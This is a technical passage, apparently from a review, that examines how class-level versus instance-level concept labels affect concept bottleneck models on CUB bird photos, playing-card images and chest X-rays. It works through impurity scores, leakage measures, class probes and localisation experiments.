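It is hard to say whether an error rate of 14% is realistic. Bader and colleagues cite Van Horn and colleagues for CUB's labelling errors, but that work measured errors in the species labels. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked the whole dataset and found 494 photographs with the wrong species label. Of these, 252 showed birds outside the 200 species and 242 belonged in a different class. Van Horn and colleagues put this at about 4.4% of the dataset, though 494 out of 11,788 is nearer 4.2%. A mislabelled photograph receives the concepts of the wrong species. Even if the wrong species differed from the right one on 32% of concepts, these photographs would explain only about 1.3 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement.

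Their comparison of annotators suggests that how often people mislabel an attribute depends on which attribute it is. Mechanical Turk workers marked body parts as accurately as volunteer bird enthusiasts did. But when the workers chose a bird's species from 37 candidates, their answers were wrong more than 30% of the time, even after the researchers combined ten per photograph. Judging whether a wing is black is more like marking body parts, but telling apart similar bill shapes may be more like naming species. People make few mistakes when an attribute is easy to see. In a test by Bader and colleagues, volunteers picked the intended attribute on 94.0% of synthetic images, which the researchers had selected because they showed the attribute clearly.

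A concept accuracy of 85% is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the species. An accuracy of 95% is much stronger evidence, because a model that doesn't use the species could reach it only if it detected the concepts almost perfectly and the annotators got more than a quarter of their questions wrong.

In Saralajew and colleagues' own results, CBMs and CEMs trained only on instance-level labels matched the class-level labels on 84.1% of pairs, just above the supposed limit. The models may have detected attributes and averaged out the annotators' random errors, or they may have recognised the species and predicted its majority values.

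## Purity scores and probes for class information

Concept accuracy cannot show whether a concept score contains more information than its label. To test for this, researchers have developed impurity scores, which measure how well concept units predict the labels of other concepts, and class probes, which measure how well the units together predict the species.

### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed two impurity scores in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. Because concept labels are often correlated, even a pure unit helps to predict other concepts. The oracle impurity score (OIS) therefore compares how well unit $i$ predicts concept $j$ with how well the label of concept $i$ predicts concept $j$.

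To measure this, one trains a small neural network to predict the label of concept $j$ from the score of unit $i$ alone, and tests it on images held back from its training. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher prediction than a random image without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUCs for all pairs of concepts form a $k \times k$ purity matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. Repeating the procedure with the labels in place of the scores gives the oracle matrix $\pi(c, c)$. The impurity score is

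$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two AUCs between 0.5 and 1 differ by at most 0.5, so the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the 112 CUB concepts, each matrix requires 12,544 small networks.

As an example with two concepts, take 100 photographs with these labels:

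| | Black tail | No black tail |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 40 | 10 |
| No black wing | 10 | 40 |

The "black wing" label predicts itself with an AUC of 1. If one photograph with a black tail and one without are picked at random, the wing label is higher for the black-tailed bird in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of such pairs and tied in 32%. Ties count as half, so the wing label predicts the tail label with an AUC of $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$. The tail label predicts the wing label equally well.

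Now suppose the wing unit outputs 0.99 when wing and tail are both black, 0.96 when only the wing is, 0.04 when only the tail is, and 0.01 when neither is. Its concept accuracy is 100%, because every score rounds to the right label. But a small network can learn that 0.99 and 0.04 both indicate a black tail, so the unit predicts the tail with an AUC of 1, compared with 0.8 for its label. If the tail unit simply outputs its own label, the two matrices are

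$$\pi(\hat{c}, c) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi(c, c) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

They differ in one entry, by 0.2, and the OIS is $\frac{2}{2} \times 0.2 = 0.2$.

The OIS also rises when a unit contains too little information. If the wing unit gave every photograph the same score, both of its AUCs would be 0.5, and the OIS would be $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58$. This useless unit would look almost three times as impure as the one that reveals the tail, so the OIS has to be read alongside concept accuracy.

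Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on artificial data with five correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the choice of slice to encode the other four concepts. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones, while several older measures of how well a representation separates its factors hardly changed.

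The OIS of 22.6% is too low. Each impure score contained enough information to predict all five concepts perfectly, so the formula should give about 75% at the correlations used. The small networks evidently recovered only part of that information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found on another dataset that the OIS was stable once the networks had at least 32 hidden units, but a low OIS can still mean that the networks missed finely encoded information.

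### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several units that individually reveal little. The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to find it. For concept $j$ and a threshold $\beta$, the niche is the set of units whose scores have an absolute correlation above $\beta$ with the label of concept $j$. One removes these units and measures the AUC with which a classifier predicts the concept from the remaining ones. Calling this AUC $\text{NI}_j(\beta)$, the score is its average over all concepts and thresholds:

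$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{NI}_j(\beta)\, d\beta$$

A value near 0.5 means that units outside the niche carry no information about the concept, and a value near 1 means that they are enough to predict it.

In the example with 100 photographs, suppose both units output exactly their own labels. Each unit then has a correlation of 0.6 with the other unit's label. For thresholds below 0.6, the niche contains both units, so no unit remains to predict the concept and the AUC is 0.5. For thresholds above 0.6, the other concept's unit remains and can predict the concept with an AUC of 0.8. The NIS is therefore up to $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.62$, although both units are perfectly pure.

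The value exceeds 0.5 because the NIS, unlike the OIS, does not subtract the information the labels contain about each other. In the artificial test with five concepts, the pure scores had an NIS of 66% and the impure ones 72%. On a dataset with correlated concepts, the NIS can help compare models, but its absolute value is hard to interpret.

### Impurity scores on CUB

The 2023 paper gives CUB as an example of strongly correlated concept labels, but its experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CBM on images of simple shapes, giving each image a 75% chance of having a background colour specific to its class. On images without these backgrounds, this CBM predicted the concepts about as well as one trained on clean images, but it was much worse at predicting the class. Both of its impurity scores were higher. The scores revealed a problem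 that concept accuracy did not, but the concept labels in this dataset vary within a class, so class lookup could not have reproduced them.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) propose a training penalty on the information that concept scores retain about the image, and they compute both purity scores on CUB. Without the penalty, the OIS was about 4% for two CBMs with hard scores and 8.7% for IntCEM, a version of the CEM designed for interventions. The penalty lowered these values, to about 6% for IntCEM. When they left out the half of the concepts most useful for predicting the species, the OIS of the two hard CBMs rose to between 14% and 16%, which fits the idea that units take on extra information when useful concepts are missing.

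The row of their results for the jointly trained CBM with soft scores is best ignored. Its OIS and NIS are identical, including the margins of error, to those of the pure artificial scores in the 2023 paper, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

The CUB models in this comparison have concept accuracies of about 95%, which suggests that Galliamov and colleagues used class-level labels. With such labels, a low OIS is weaker evidence than it seems that a unit represents its concept as intended.

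### Why class lookup counts as pure

If every unit performs perfect class lookup, their scores equal the class-level labels, so the purity matrix equals the oracle matrix and the OIS is zero. The formula does not use the image, so how the units computed their scores does not affect the OIS.

With class-level labels, the OIS can even rank class lookup above faithful detection. Take the same 100 photographs, treat their labels as class-level, and suppose that the wing is hidden in a fifth of them and the tail, independently, in another fifth. A wing detector that relies on visible evidence outputs 0 when the wing is hidden. Its AUC for the wing label falls from 1 to 0.9, and its AUC for the tail label from 0.8 to 0.74. With a tail detector of the same kind, the OIS is

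$$\sqrt{2\,(0.1^2 + 0.06^2)} \approx 0.16$$

Two units that look up their labels by species would score 0. Computing the OIS against instance-level labels would remove this advantage, since class lookup would no longer match the labels exactly, but it would also penalise a good detector for the annotators' mistakes.

Raman and colleagues found a similar failure of the purity scores in an experiment. They generated images with two positions, each holding a triangle or a square, and trained CBMs with three to seven layers to predict the shape at each position. All the models reached perfect concept accuracy. The researchers then searched for changes outside the relevant shape that would alter a concept's score as much as possible. These changes moved the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer models. Yet at every depth the OIS stayed between 0.05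 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, which would suggest that the models had no impurities.

The shapes at the two positions were independent, so these models had no shortcut to learn. The search could also produce images unlike any in the training data, and a concept score that changes on such an image may still depend on the right shape in ordinary images. In a milder test, Raman and colleagues masked objects in synthetic images, and a seven-layer CBM responded mainly to the relevant object. The search experiment therefore shows that impurity scores do not measure how a model responds to changes in the image. It isn't evidence of class lookup, and the argument for the blind spot on CUB depends on the formula.

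### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory offers another way to compare scores with labels. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage with it. Unit $i$ has interconcept leakage if its score $\hat{C}_i$ contains more information about another concept than its label does:

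$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

It has task leakage if its score contains more information about the class than its label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues (2025) developed a score for each form of leakage. They found both interconcept leakage and task leakage in CEMs. They regard the task leakage as part of the design because the vectors are meant to give the class predictor more information. A separate score for task leakage is useful because the OIS compares concepts only with other concepts and detects class information indirectly.

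In the earlier example with four species, A and B have black wings, and C and D do not. If the species are equally common, identifying one takes two bits, and the "black wing" label provides one of them. A soft score of 0.99 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.01 for D identifies the species completely, so under these definitions it has one bit of task leakage, which disappears if the score is rounded to 0 or 1.

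A unit that recognises the species and returns the stored label outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0. This output carries one bit, the same as the label, so its measured leakage is zero. Any class-level label is a function of the species, so $I(C_j; Y) = H(C_j)$, and perfect class lookup matches this value exactly. Measuring in bits therefore still can't detect perfect class lookup, because the unit is still compared with the label.

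Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous scores, especially for long vectors. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) checked their estimates on generated data with an adjustable amount of leakage. They computed each class from the true concepts and a leakage term, which held information from the input that the concepts left out. They could vary how much of the input went into the concepts and how much of the remainder went into the leakage term. Researchers cannot set or observe the true amount of leakage on CUB, so estimates there are harder to verify.

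### Class probes on CBMs and CEMs

A class probe needs no concept labels, so a model cannot satisfy it by using class lookup to match them. Saralajew and colleagues trained CBMs and CEMs on CUB, froze them, and recorded their 112 concept scores for each photograph. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores. They repeated this with the scores rounded to 0 or 1 and, for the CEM, with its internal vectors. The CBMs were jointly trained. Each figure below is an average over three runs, and native accuracy is the accuracy of the model's own class predictor.

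| Model | Training labels | Native accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | n/a |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | n/a |
| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

The CEM predicts the species more accurately than the linear probe on its soft scores, by 7 percentage points with class-level labels and 15 with instance-level labels. The linear probe on the vectors comes within two points of the CEM's own accuracy in both cases, so linear probes can find the information when it is present. A user who sees only a CEM's concept scores therefore misses some of the information behind its predictions.

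The CBM also has a gap (3.6 points with class-level labels), although its class predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Information may reach the class predictor by a route around the concepts, or the gap may arise because the class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was fitted afterwards. The second explanation is more plausible, since a CBM by definition has no route around the concepts.

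Rounding the scores of models trained on class-level labels lowers the probe's performance by less than one point, as one would expect if the units reproduce labels that are unique to each species. With instance-level labels, rounding lowers it by 5 points for the CBM and 13 for the CEM, so more of the class information is in the exact values of the scores. Hard scores, a common remedy for leakage, therefore remove almost no class information when models are trained on class-level labels.

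The 69% figure is below the 100% that the class-level labels allow and well above the 37.5% that a classifier reached with the annotators' labels. It leaves room for improvement if concept scores are meant to describe the usual appearance of the species, but it is surprisingly high if they are meant to describe the photograph, even allowing for the annotators' mistakes.

A probe on the hard scores of the CBM trained on instance-level labels reaches 52.1%, which also exceeds 37.5%. Rounding removes the finer visual detail in the soft scores, so that detail cannot directly explain the result. The CBM may have averaged out annotators' errors and learned cleaner attributes than any single annotator recorded. Joint training may also have pushed the scores towards features that separate the species.

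Probe accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened, because accurate attribute detectors would also carry a lot of information about the species. To find out where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues changed the input available to the units and how the units were trained.

### How class information gets into the scores

The concept models built for this experiment all share one design. At every position in the image, the network computes a separate feature vector for each concept and compares it with a learned vector for that concept. The best match anywhere in the image becomes the concept score. A probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores, so it can get class information only through those scores.

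The models differed mainly in how much of the image each feature could depend on. Each feature in ResNet50 covers most or all of the image, while each feature in the BagNets depends only on a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. All models in the table learned from class-level labels, and only the last was also trained to predict the species.

| Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe on soft scores |
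|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The whole-image model was never trained to predict the species, yet the species can be predicted from its concept scores with 72% accuracy, about as high as the native accuracy of the jointly trained CBM. Training on class-level concept labels is therefore enough for concept scores to contain this much class information, even without joint training.

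Probe accuracy falls by 29 points when whole-image features are replaced with 33-pixel patches. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the whole-image model's scores comes from visual context beyond a local patch. That is consistent with class lookup, in which a unit recognises the bird as a whole. But concept accuracy falls as well, perhaps because the patches are too small to show a wing pattern or the shape of a tail. With class-level labels, scores that match the labels better also identify the species better, so concept accuracy and probe accuracy are bound to be related. At 9 pixels, concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% that a model would get by always answering "absent", so the 15.9% probe accuracy is little evidence about class lookup.

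Joint training gives a clearer result. Training the model with 33-pixel patches on the species as well raises probe accuracy on species from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The extra class information in the concept scores cannot be a by-product of better concept prediction, so it must come from the species training.

Saralajew and colleagues also point out that the 43% for 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the same design trained on instance-level labels reached only 25%, 12.5 percentage points below 37.5%. Even if the scores carry a similar amount of class information, they may not rely on the right part of the bird, since a 33-pixel patch can show enough of the head to help identify the species.

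An ordinary CBM computes all its concept scores from one shared set of features, and Saralajew and colleagues suspected that this sharing carries class information from one concept to another. But when they made the concepts share a single vector at each position, probe accuracy fell from 72% to 65% with whole-image features and from 43% to 21% with 33-pixel patches. They attribute the drop to their scoring rule, under which one vector cannot closely match several different concepts. The result therefore gives little evidence about how much sharing spreads class information in a standard CBM.

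The length of the feature vector was another suspect. A standard CBM computes the score of concept $i$ as

$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $g$ is the shared feature vector, $w_i$ the weight vector of the concept and $\theta_i$ the angle between them. A longer $g$ makes every score more extreme at once, whichever concepts are present. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the lengths carry class information. Their main experiment gives a reason for caution, because it also fixes the lengths, and the whole-image model with shared features still reached 65%. The collapse may partly reflect how hard it was to train a class predictor on scores confined to a narrow range.

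The experiment uses joint training only with 33-pixel patches, so it does not show how much joint training would add to whole-image features, and it compares patch sizes only with class-level labels. ResNet50 and the BagNets may also differ in more than the size of the image region they use. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence about how class information gets in, and do not calculate how much of a standard CBM's accuracy each route explains.

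### When leakage is useful

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the paper that introduced the impurity scores, now disputes this. The 2026 paper argues that some leakage is often necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A list is complete if the image adds nothing about the class once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

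A model restricted to a list of concepts will make avoidable mistakes in recognising reptiles if the list lacks "scales". Asking experts for more concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts automatically, but models built from those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests their lists are incomplete too.

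Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB by training CBMs with soft scores on different numbers of concepts. Leaving out concepts reduced species accuracy more in models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and proposes encouraging this by training the model to predict the class well even when all the concepts are set to their true values.

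An obvious objection is that users can no longer reconstruct a prediction from the concepts they see. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, because unlisted concepts cannot appear in an explanation. The reply is fair but incomplete. In a model without leakage, lower accuracy reveals that concepts are missing, but leakage can hide this.

How far the defence applies to CUB depends on which labels are used. The 112 concepts look incomplete under the annotators' noisy labels, but they are complete by construction under the class-level labels, which determine the species. In that case $H(Y \mid C) = 0$, so the image adds no information about the species beyond the concepts. A model trained on all 112 class-level labels therefore has no missing concepts that leakage would need to compensate for. However, this completeness comes from majority voting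 and does not mean that the attributes visible in a photograph are enough to identify the bird.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be useful and do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy, but they argue that one should find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts with it. Class lookup also raises a problem that the defence of leakage does not address. A "black wing" score might contain extra information that helps the class predictor while still depending on the wing. But if the score is computed from the head, it is a poor guide to the wing in the photograph, however complete the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but considers them a general weakness of deep networks and does not defend them.

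## Training the same model on class-level and on instance-level labels

A probe can find class information in concept scores, but it can't show which part of the image it came from. Researchers can test whether class-level labels make concept units respond to the wrong part by training the same architecture on each kind of label and comparing where the units respond. Furby and colleagues did this with playing cards and chest X-rays, and Saralajew and colleagues did it with CUB.

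### Playing cards with fixed and varied hands

Earlier studies had found that concept units trained on CUB often respond to irrelevant parts of the image. Furby and colleagues suspected that the labels caused this, not the design of CBMs, so they made three datasets of playing-card images in which every card labelled as present is visible. Each dataset has 10,000 images, 7,000 for training, and each image shows three cards in a row on a random background. The concepts are the cards and the class is the poker hand, as in the earlier class-level example.

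- Random cards has instance-level labels for all 52 cards. Each image shows a random draw, so the cards are uncorrelated, but the classes are very uneven. The training set has 5,191 images of the lowest hand, "high card", and only 20 of a straight flush.
- Poker cards also has instance-level labels for all 52 cards, but the classes are balanced. Only 48 different straight flushes exist, so the 1,166 training images of that class repeat them, and some cards appear together more often than others.
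- Class-level poker cards is the earlier example, with only 11 cards and one fixed hand per class.

The CBMs had an average concept accuracy above 99.8% on all three datasets, so accuracy alone would have suggested that they had all learned to recognise the cards.

Furby and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which pixels each unit used. This method works backwards through the network from a concept score, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer according to how much they contributed, until it reaches the pixels. The amount assigned to each pixel is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For each concept, the researchers calculated what share of the relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. If a unit used all three cards equally, the share would be a third.

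With instance-level labels, the correct card received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance and 10% to 30% of the negative relevance for most concepts. In an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it received about 30% to 40% of each, close to an even spread across the cards. With class-level labels, it received a low share of the positive relevance for most concepts.

Hidden cards and labelling errors cannot explain this result, because there were none. Concepts can become blurred simply because they occur together.

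The share was high for three of the 11 cards in the class-level dataset: the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades and the Five of Clubs. Furby and colleagues explain the result for the Four of Clubs by the variety of cards that accompany it. But the Three of Hearts and the Four of Diamonds also appear in two hands each, with entirely different companions, and their units did not do as well. The list of hands suggests a more specific explanation:

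| Hand | Cards | Cards found in no other hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ | 2♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ | None |
| Straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ | None |
| Flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ | 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ | 5♣ |
| High card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ | None |

A card found in only one hand identifies that hand, so a network that recognises it can infer the other two cards. The Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades are the only cards that never appear with such a card. No single card identifies the class of the hands they appear in, and recognising each Four may be the easiest way to predict its label.

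The Five of Clubs also fits this explanation. It identifies the pair, and Furby and colleagues found that the units for the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts responded to it too. They do not count its high share as evidence that its unit had learned the right card, because the network used that card for several concepts. With only 11 cards the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the units recognised the class from its most distinctive part and inferred the rest.

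### Impurity scores for the playing cards

Furby and colleagues also computed the oracle impurity score (OIS), which compares how well units and labels predict other concepts. They averaged 15 measurements for each dataset:

| Training data | OIS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Poker cards | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random cards | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Class-level poker cards | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Half the OIS is the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the purity matrix and the oracle matrix, so the typical difference in AUC was about 0.10 for the two instance-level datasets and 0.13 for the class-level one. The gap between these two values is modest compared with the difference in relevance. Even units that responded mainly to the right card had an OIS of about 0.2.

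The OIS is slightly higher for the models trained on random cards than for those trained on poker cards, probably because Furby and colleagues tested both on poker cards. The models trained on random cards had not learned the correlations in the poker dataset, and the OIS also counts missing information as impurity.

In the class-level models, the score for the Four of Clubs accurately predicted the Six and Nine of Diamonds, which never appear with it. Furby and colleagues see no direct link between these cards, but the labels do provide a clue, because a hand with the Four of Clubs cannot be the flush. If the six hands are equally common, the absence of the Four of Clubs predicts the Six of Diamonds with an AUC of

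$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

since two of the five hands without the Six of Diamonds contain the Four of Clubs. The unit can do better than this because its soft score can take different values for different hands in which the card is absent.

### What else differed between the card datasets

The class-level dataset has 11 concepts and six different hands, compared with 52 concepts and thousands of hands in the instance-level dataset. Three cards from a full pack can form 22,100 different hands, so randomly drawn hands seldom repeat across 7,000 training images. In the class-level dataset, each hand appears in more than a thousand training images if the classes are balanced.

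The class-level and instance-level datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. In the class-level dataset, every image of a class shows the same three cards, so labelling the images one at a time would give the same labels. The experiment therefore compares classes whose hands are fixed with classes whose hands vary. In CUB, by contrast, the birds and their poses vary within a species, and majority voting removes that variation from the labels.

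One could separate these factors by drawing hands at random from the same 11 cards, which can form 165 combinations. If the units then responded to the right cards, the smaller vocabulary could not be the cause of the blurring. Furby and colleagues conclude that varied combinations and accurate labels matter most, and that instance-level labels make both much easier to achieve. They do not claim that instance-level labels are necessary.

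The results also depend on how well relevance maps show what a network uses. Furby and colleagues tried two versions of another method, integrated gradients, on the instance-level models. The maps mostly agreed with those from the first method, but in one example, one version highlighted the wrong card for the King of Hearts. Errors in the maps alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 70% and an even spread, but the exact shares should be treated as approximate.

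### Chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert. They used 13 of its 14 labels as concepts and the other, "no finding", as the class to predict. Software extracted the training labels from radiology reports, so they contain errors, unlike the card labels. The researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

For the class-level versions, they took the most common combinations of three, four and five findings, which gave datasets of 44,974, 21,760 and 636 X-rays, compared with about 224,000 in the original. In the version with three findings, lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and support devices such as pacemakers always occur together, so a model can fit the labels without distinguishing a pacemaker from fluid around the lungs.

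The models trained on these versions highlighted nearly the same area for every finding in an X-ray. With instance-level labels, the highlighted areas differed between findings, and in the examples shown they often overlapped the areas that two radiologists had outlined.

Furby and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the radiologists' outlines. The share was higher with instance-level labels for some findings, such as consolidation and atelectasis (filled and collapsed lung tissue), but higher with class-level labels for lung opacity. No finding had an average share above 40%. They explain the lung opacity result in the same way as the Five of Clubs. If a model uses the pixels that show lung opacity for every concept, its relevance for lung opacity will appear to be in the right place.

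That explanation is plausible, but these measurements only weakly support it. Positive and negative relevance fell inside the outlines in almost equal proportions, so the maps hardly distinguished pixels that raised a score from pixels that lowered it. It is also puzzling that the jointly trained class-level models had a perfect AUC of 1.0 for every finding in their combination but an average concept accuracy of only 56% to 62%. The clearest result from the X-rays is that units respond to the same area when their labels never differ, which the card experiment had already shown under cleaner conditions.

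### Where units respond on the same bird photographs

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the main confound in these experiments by changing the labels while keeping the photographs, the 112 concepts and the architecture the same. They used their model with 33-pixel patches, trained only to predict concepts, so they could identify the exact patch behind each score without a relevance map. Training did not use CUB's keypoints, so it did not directly reward the model for picking a patch on the right part of the bird.

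They cropped the photographs to the bird and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. A response counted as correct if the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the keypoint for the right part. They tested a concept in a photograph only if it was present, the annotator was at least "probably" certain, the model predicted it and the keypoint was visible. They also left out overall size, shape and primary colour, which do not belong to a single part. The results were as follows:

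| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All concepts tested | 42% | 48% |

A model that chose a patch on the head for every concept would score close to 100% on head concepts and close to zero on tails and legs. The class-level model came fairly close to this pattern, so its 80% for the head does not show that it was good at finding heads. It was 4.4 times as accurate for head concepts as for body concepts. With instance-level labels, this ratio fell to 1.3.

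A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a randomly chosen patch would be close enough to a given keypoint about 7% of the time, or less often if the keypoint is near an edge. The instance-level model's 8% for tails is therefore no better than chance, and neither model could locate legs. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too close to the edge of the bird for the model's coarse grid of patches. Instance-level labels helped only with the body and wings.

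Saralajew and colleagues argue that the class-level model uses the head to predict labels for the rest of the bird, because a patch that identifies the species helps predict all of that species' labels. This works less well with instance-level labels, which vary within a species. The patches that the class-level model scored highest for "yellow wing" often showed heads, while the instance-level model's top patches were closer to the wing.

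Correlations between body parts, such as black heads and black wings, could also explain some of these responses. The location of a patch doesn't show whether a response comes from such a correlation or from class lookup, but the unit is poorly grounded either way.

A stricter test compares concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as "black wing" and "black tail". It measures how often the patch chosen for one concept is closer to its own part than to the other. The class-level model scored 0.519 and the instance-level model 0.569, where guessing would give 0.5. Both scores are low, so even the instance-level model often confuses parts that share a description. A small patch of black feathers may give little sign of whether it belongs to a wing or a tail.

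This comparison is much better controlled than the one with playing cards, but it still has confounds. When training on instance-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues gave less weight to uncertain annotations. Labels rated "definitely" had a weight of 1, those rated "probably" 0.75, guesses 0.4 and labels for parts that were not visible 0.1. All class-level labels had a weight of 1. Errors on hidden parts therefore counted much less in training the instance-level model. Some of its advantage may come from this weighting, and training on class-level labels with the same weights would show how much.

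The test also used different sets of predictions for the two models, about 68,000 for the class-level model and 77,000 for the instance-level one, because it counted only the concepts each model predicted. Neither result included false positives. The test does not cover standard CBMs and CEMs, whose whole-image features cannot be traced to a single patch.

### Concept accuracy compared with class lookup

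If instance-level labels teach a model to recognise attributes, one might expect it to beat the roughly 82% that perfect class lookup would score on those labels. Saralajew and colleagues tested each of their models on both kinds of label, whichever kind it was trained on. The last two rows of the table are baselines, with the figures for always answering "absent" estimated as before:

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on instance-level labels |
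|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CBM | Instance-level | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CEM | Instance-level | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| 33-pixel patches | Class-level | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| 33-pixel patches | Instance-level | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Perfect class lookup | n/a | 100% | 82% |
| Always "absent" | n/a | 80% | 75% |

None of the models trained on instance-level labels beats perfect class lookup on those labels. Models trained on class-level labels are 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate on the instance-level labels than models trained on the instance-level labels themselves. Training on the majority labels of the species thus gave better predictions of what an annotator would record about a new photograph than training on the annotators' own labels. This is possible because majority voting removes much of the noise from the training labels.

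Saralajew and colleagues point out that CBMs and CEMs trained on instance-level labels still match 84% of the class-level labels. They take this as support for instance-level training, which they think loses none of the concept quality that class-level labels can measure. That seems too favourable, because the models trained on class-level labels reach 95% and always answering "absent" would reach about 80%.

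CBMs and CEMs trained on instance-level labels are also worse at identifying the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives better overall performance as a reason for using majority voting, and these results are consistent with that reason.

The two accuracies of each model also reveal what it does when the two kinds of label disagree, which happens for about 18% of photograph-concept pairs. On those pairs, the model's answer must match exactly one of the two labels. Let $m$ be the share in which it matches the annotator. When the labels agree, the model is right or wrong by both standards, so these pairs do not affect the difference between its accuracy on instance-level labels, $a_I$, and on class-level labels, $a_C$. Therefore

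$$a_I - a_C = 0.18\,m - 0.18\,(1-m), \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a_I - a_C}{0.18}\right)$$

| Model | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 13% | 39% |
| CEM | 12% | 38% |
| 33-pixel patches | 21% | 42% |

When the annotator's label and the class-level label disagree, a CBM or CEM trained on class-level labels predicts the class-level label about seven times out of eight, so it matches the annotator only about one time in eight. If half of these disagreements were annotators' mistakes, a perfect attribute detector would match the annotator in the other half. Therefore, either annotators were wrong in most of the disagreements, or the models often predict what is typical of the species when the photograph shows something else.

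Training on instance-level labels triples the share of disagreements between the annotator and the class-level label in which CBMs and CEMs match the annotator, to almost 40%. These models may have learned to recognise more of what the annotators saw, or they may predict "absent" more often in uncertain cases. A model that always predicted "absent" would match the annotator in about 36% of the disagreements, because in nearly two thirds of them the annotator marked the concept and the class-level label did not.

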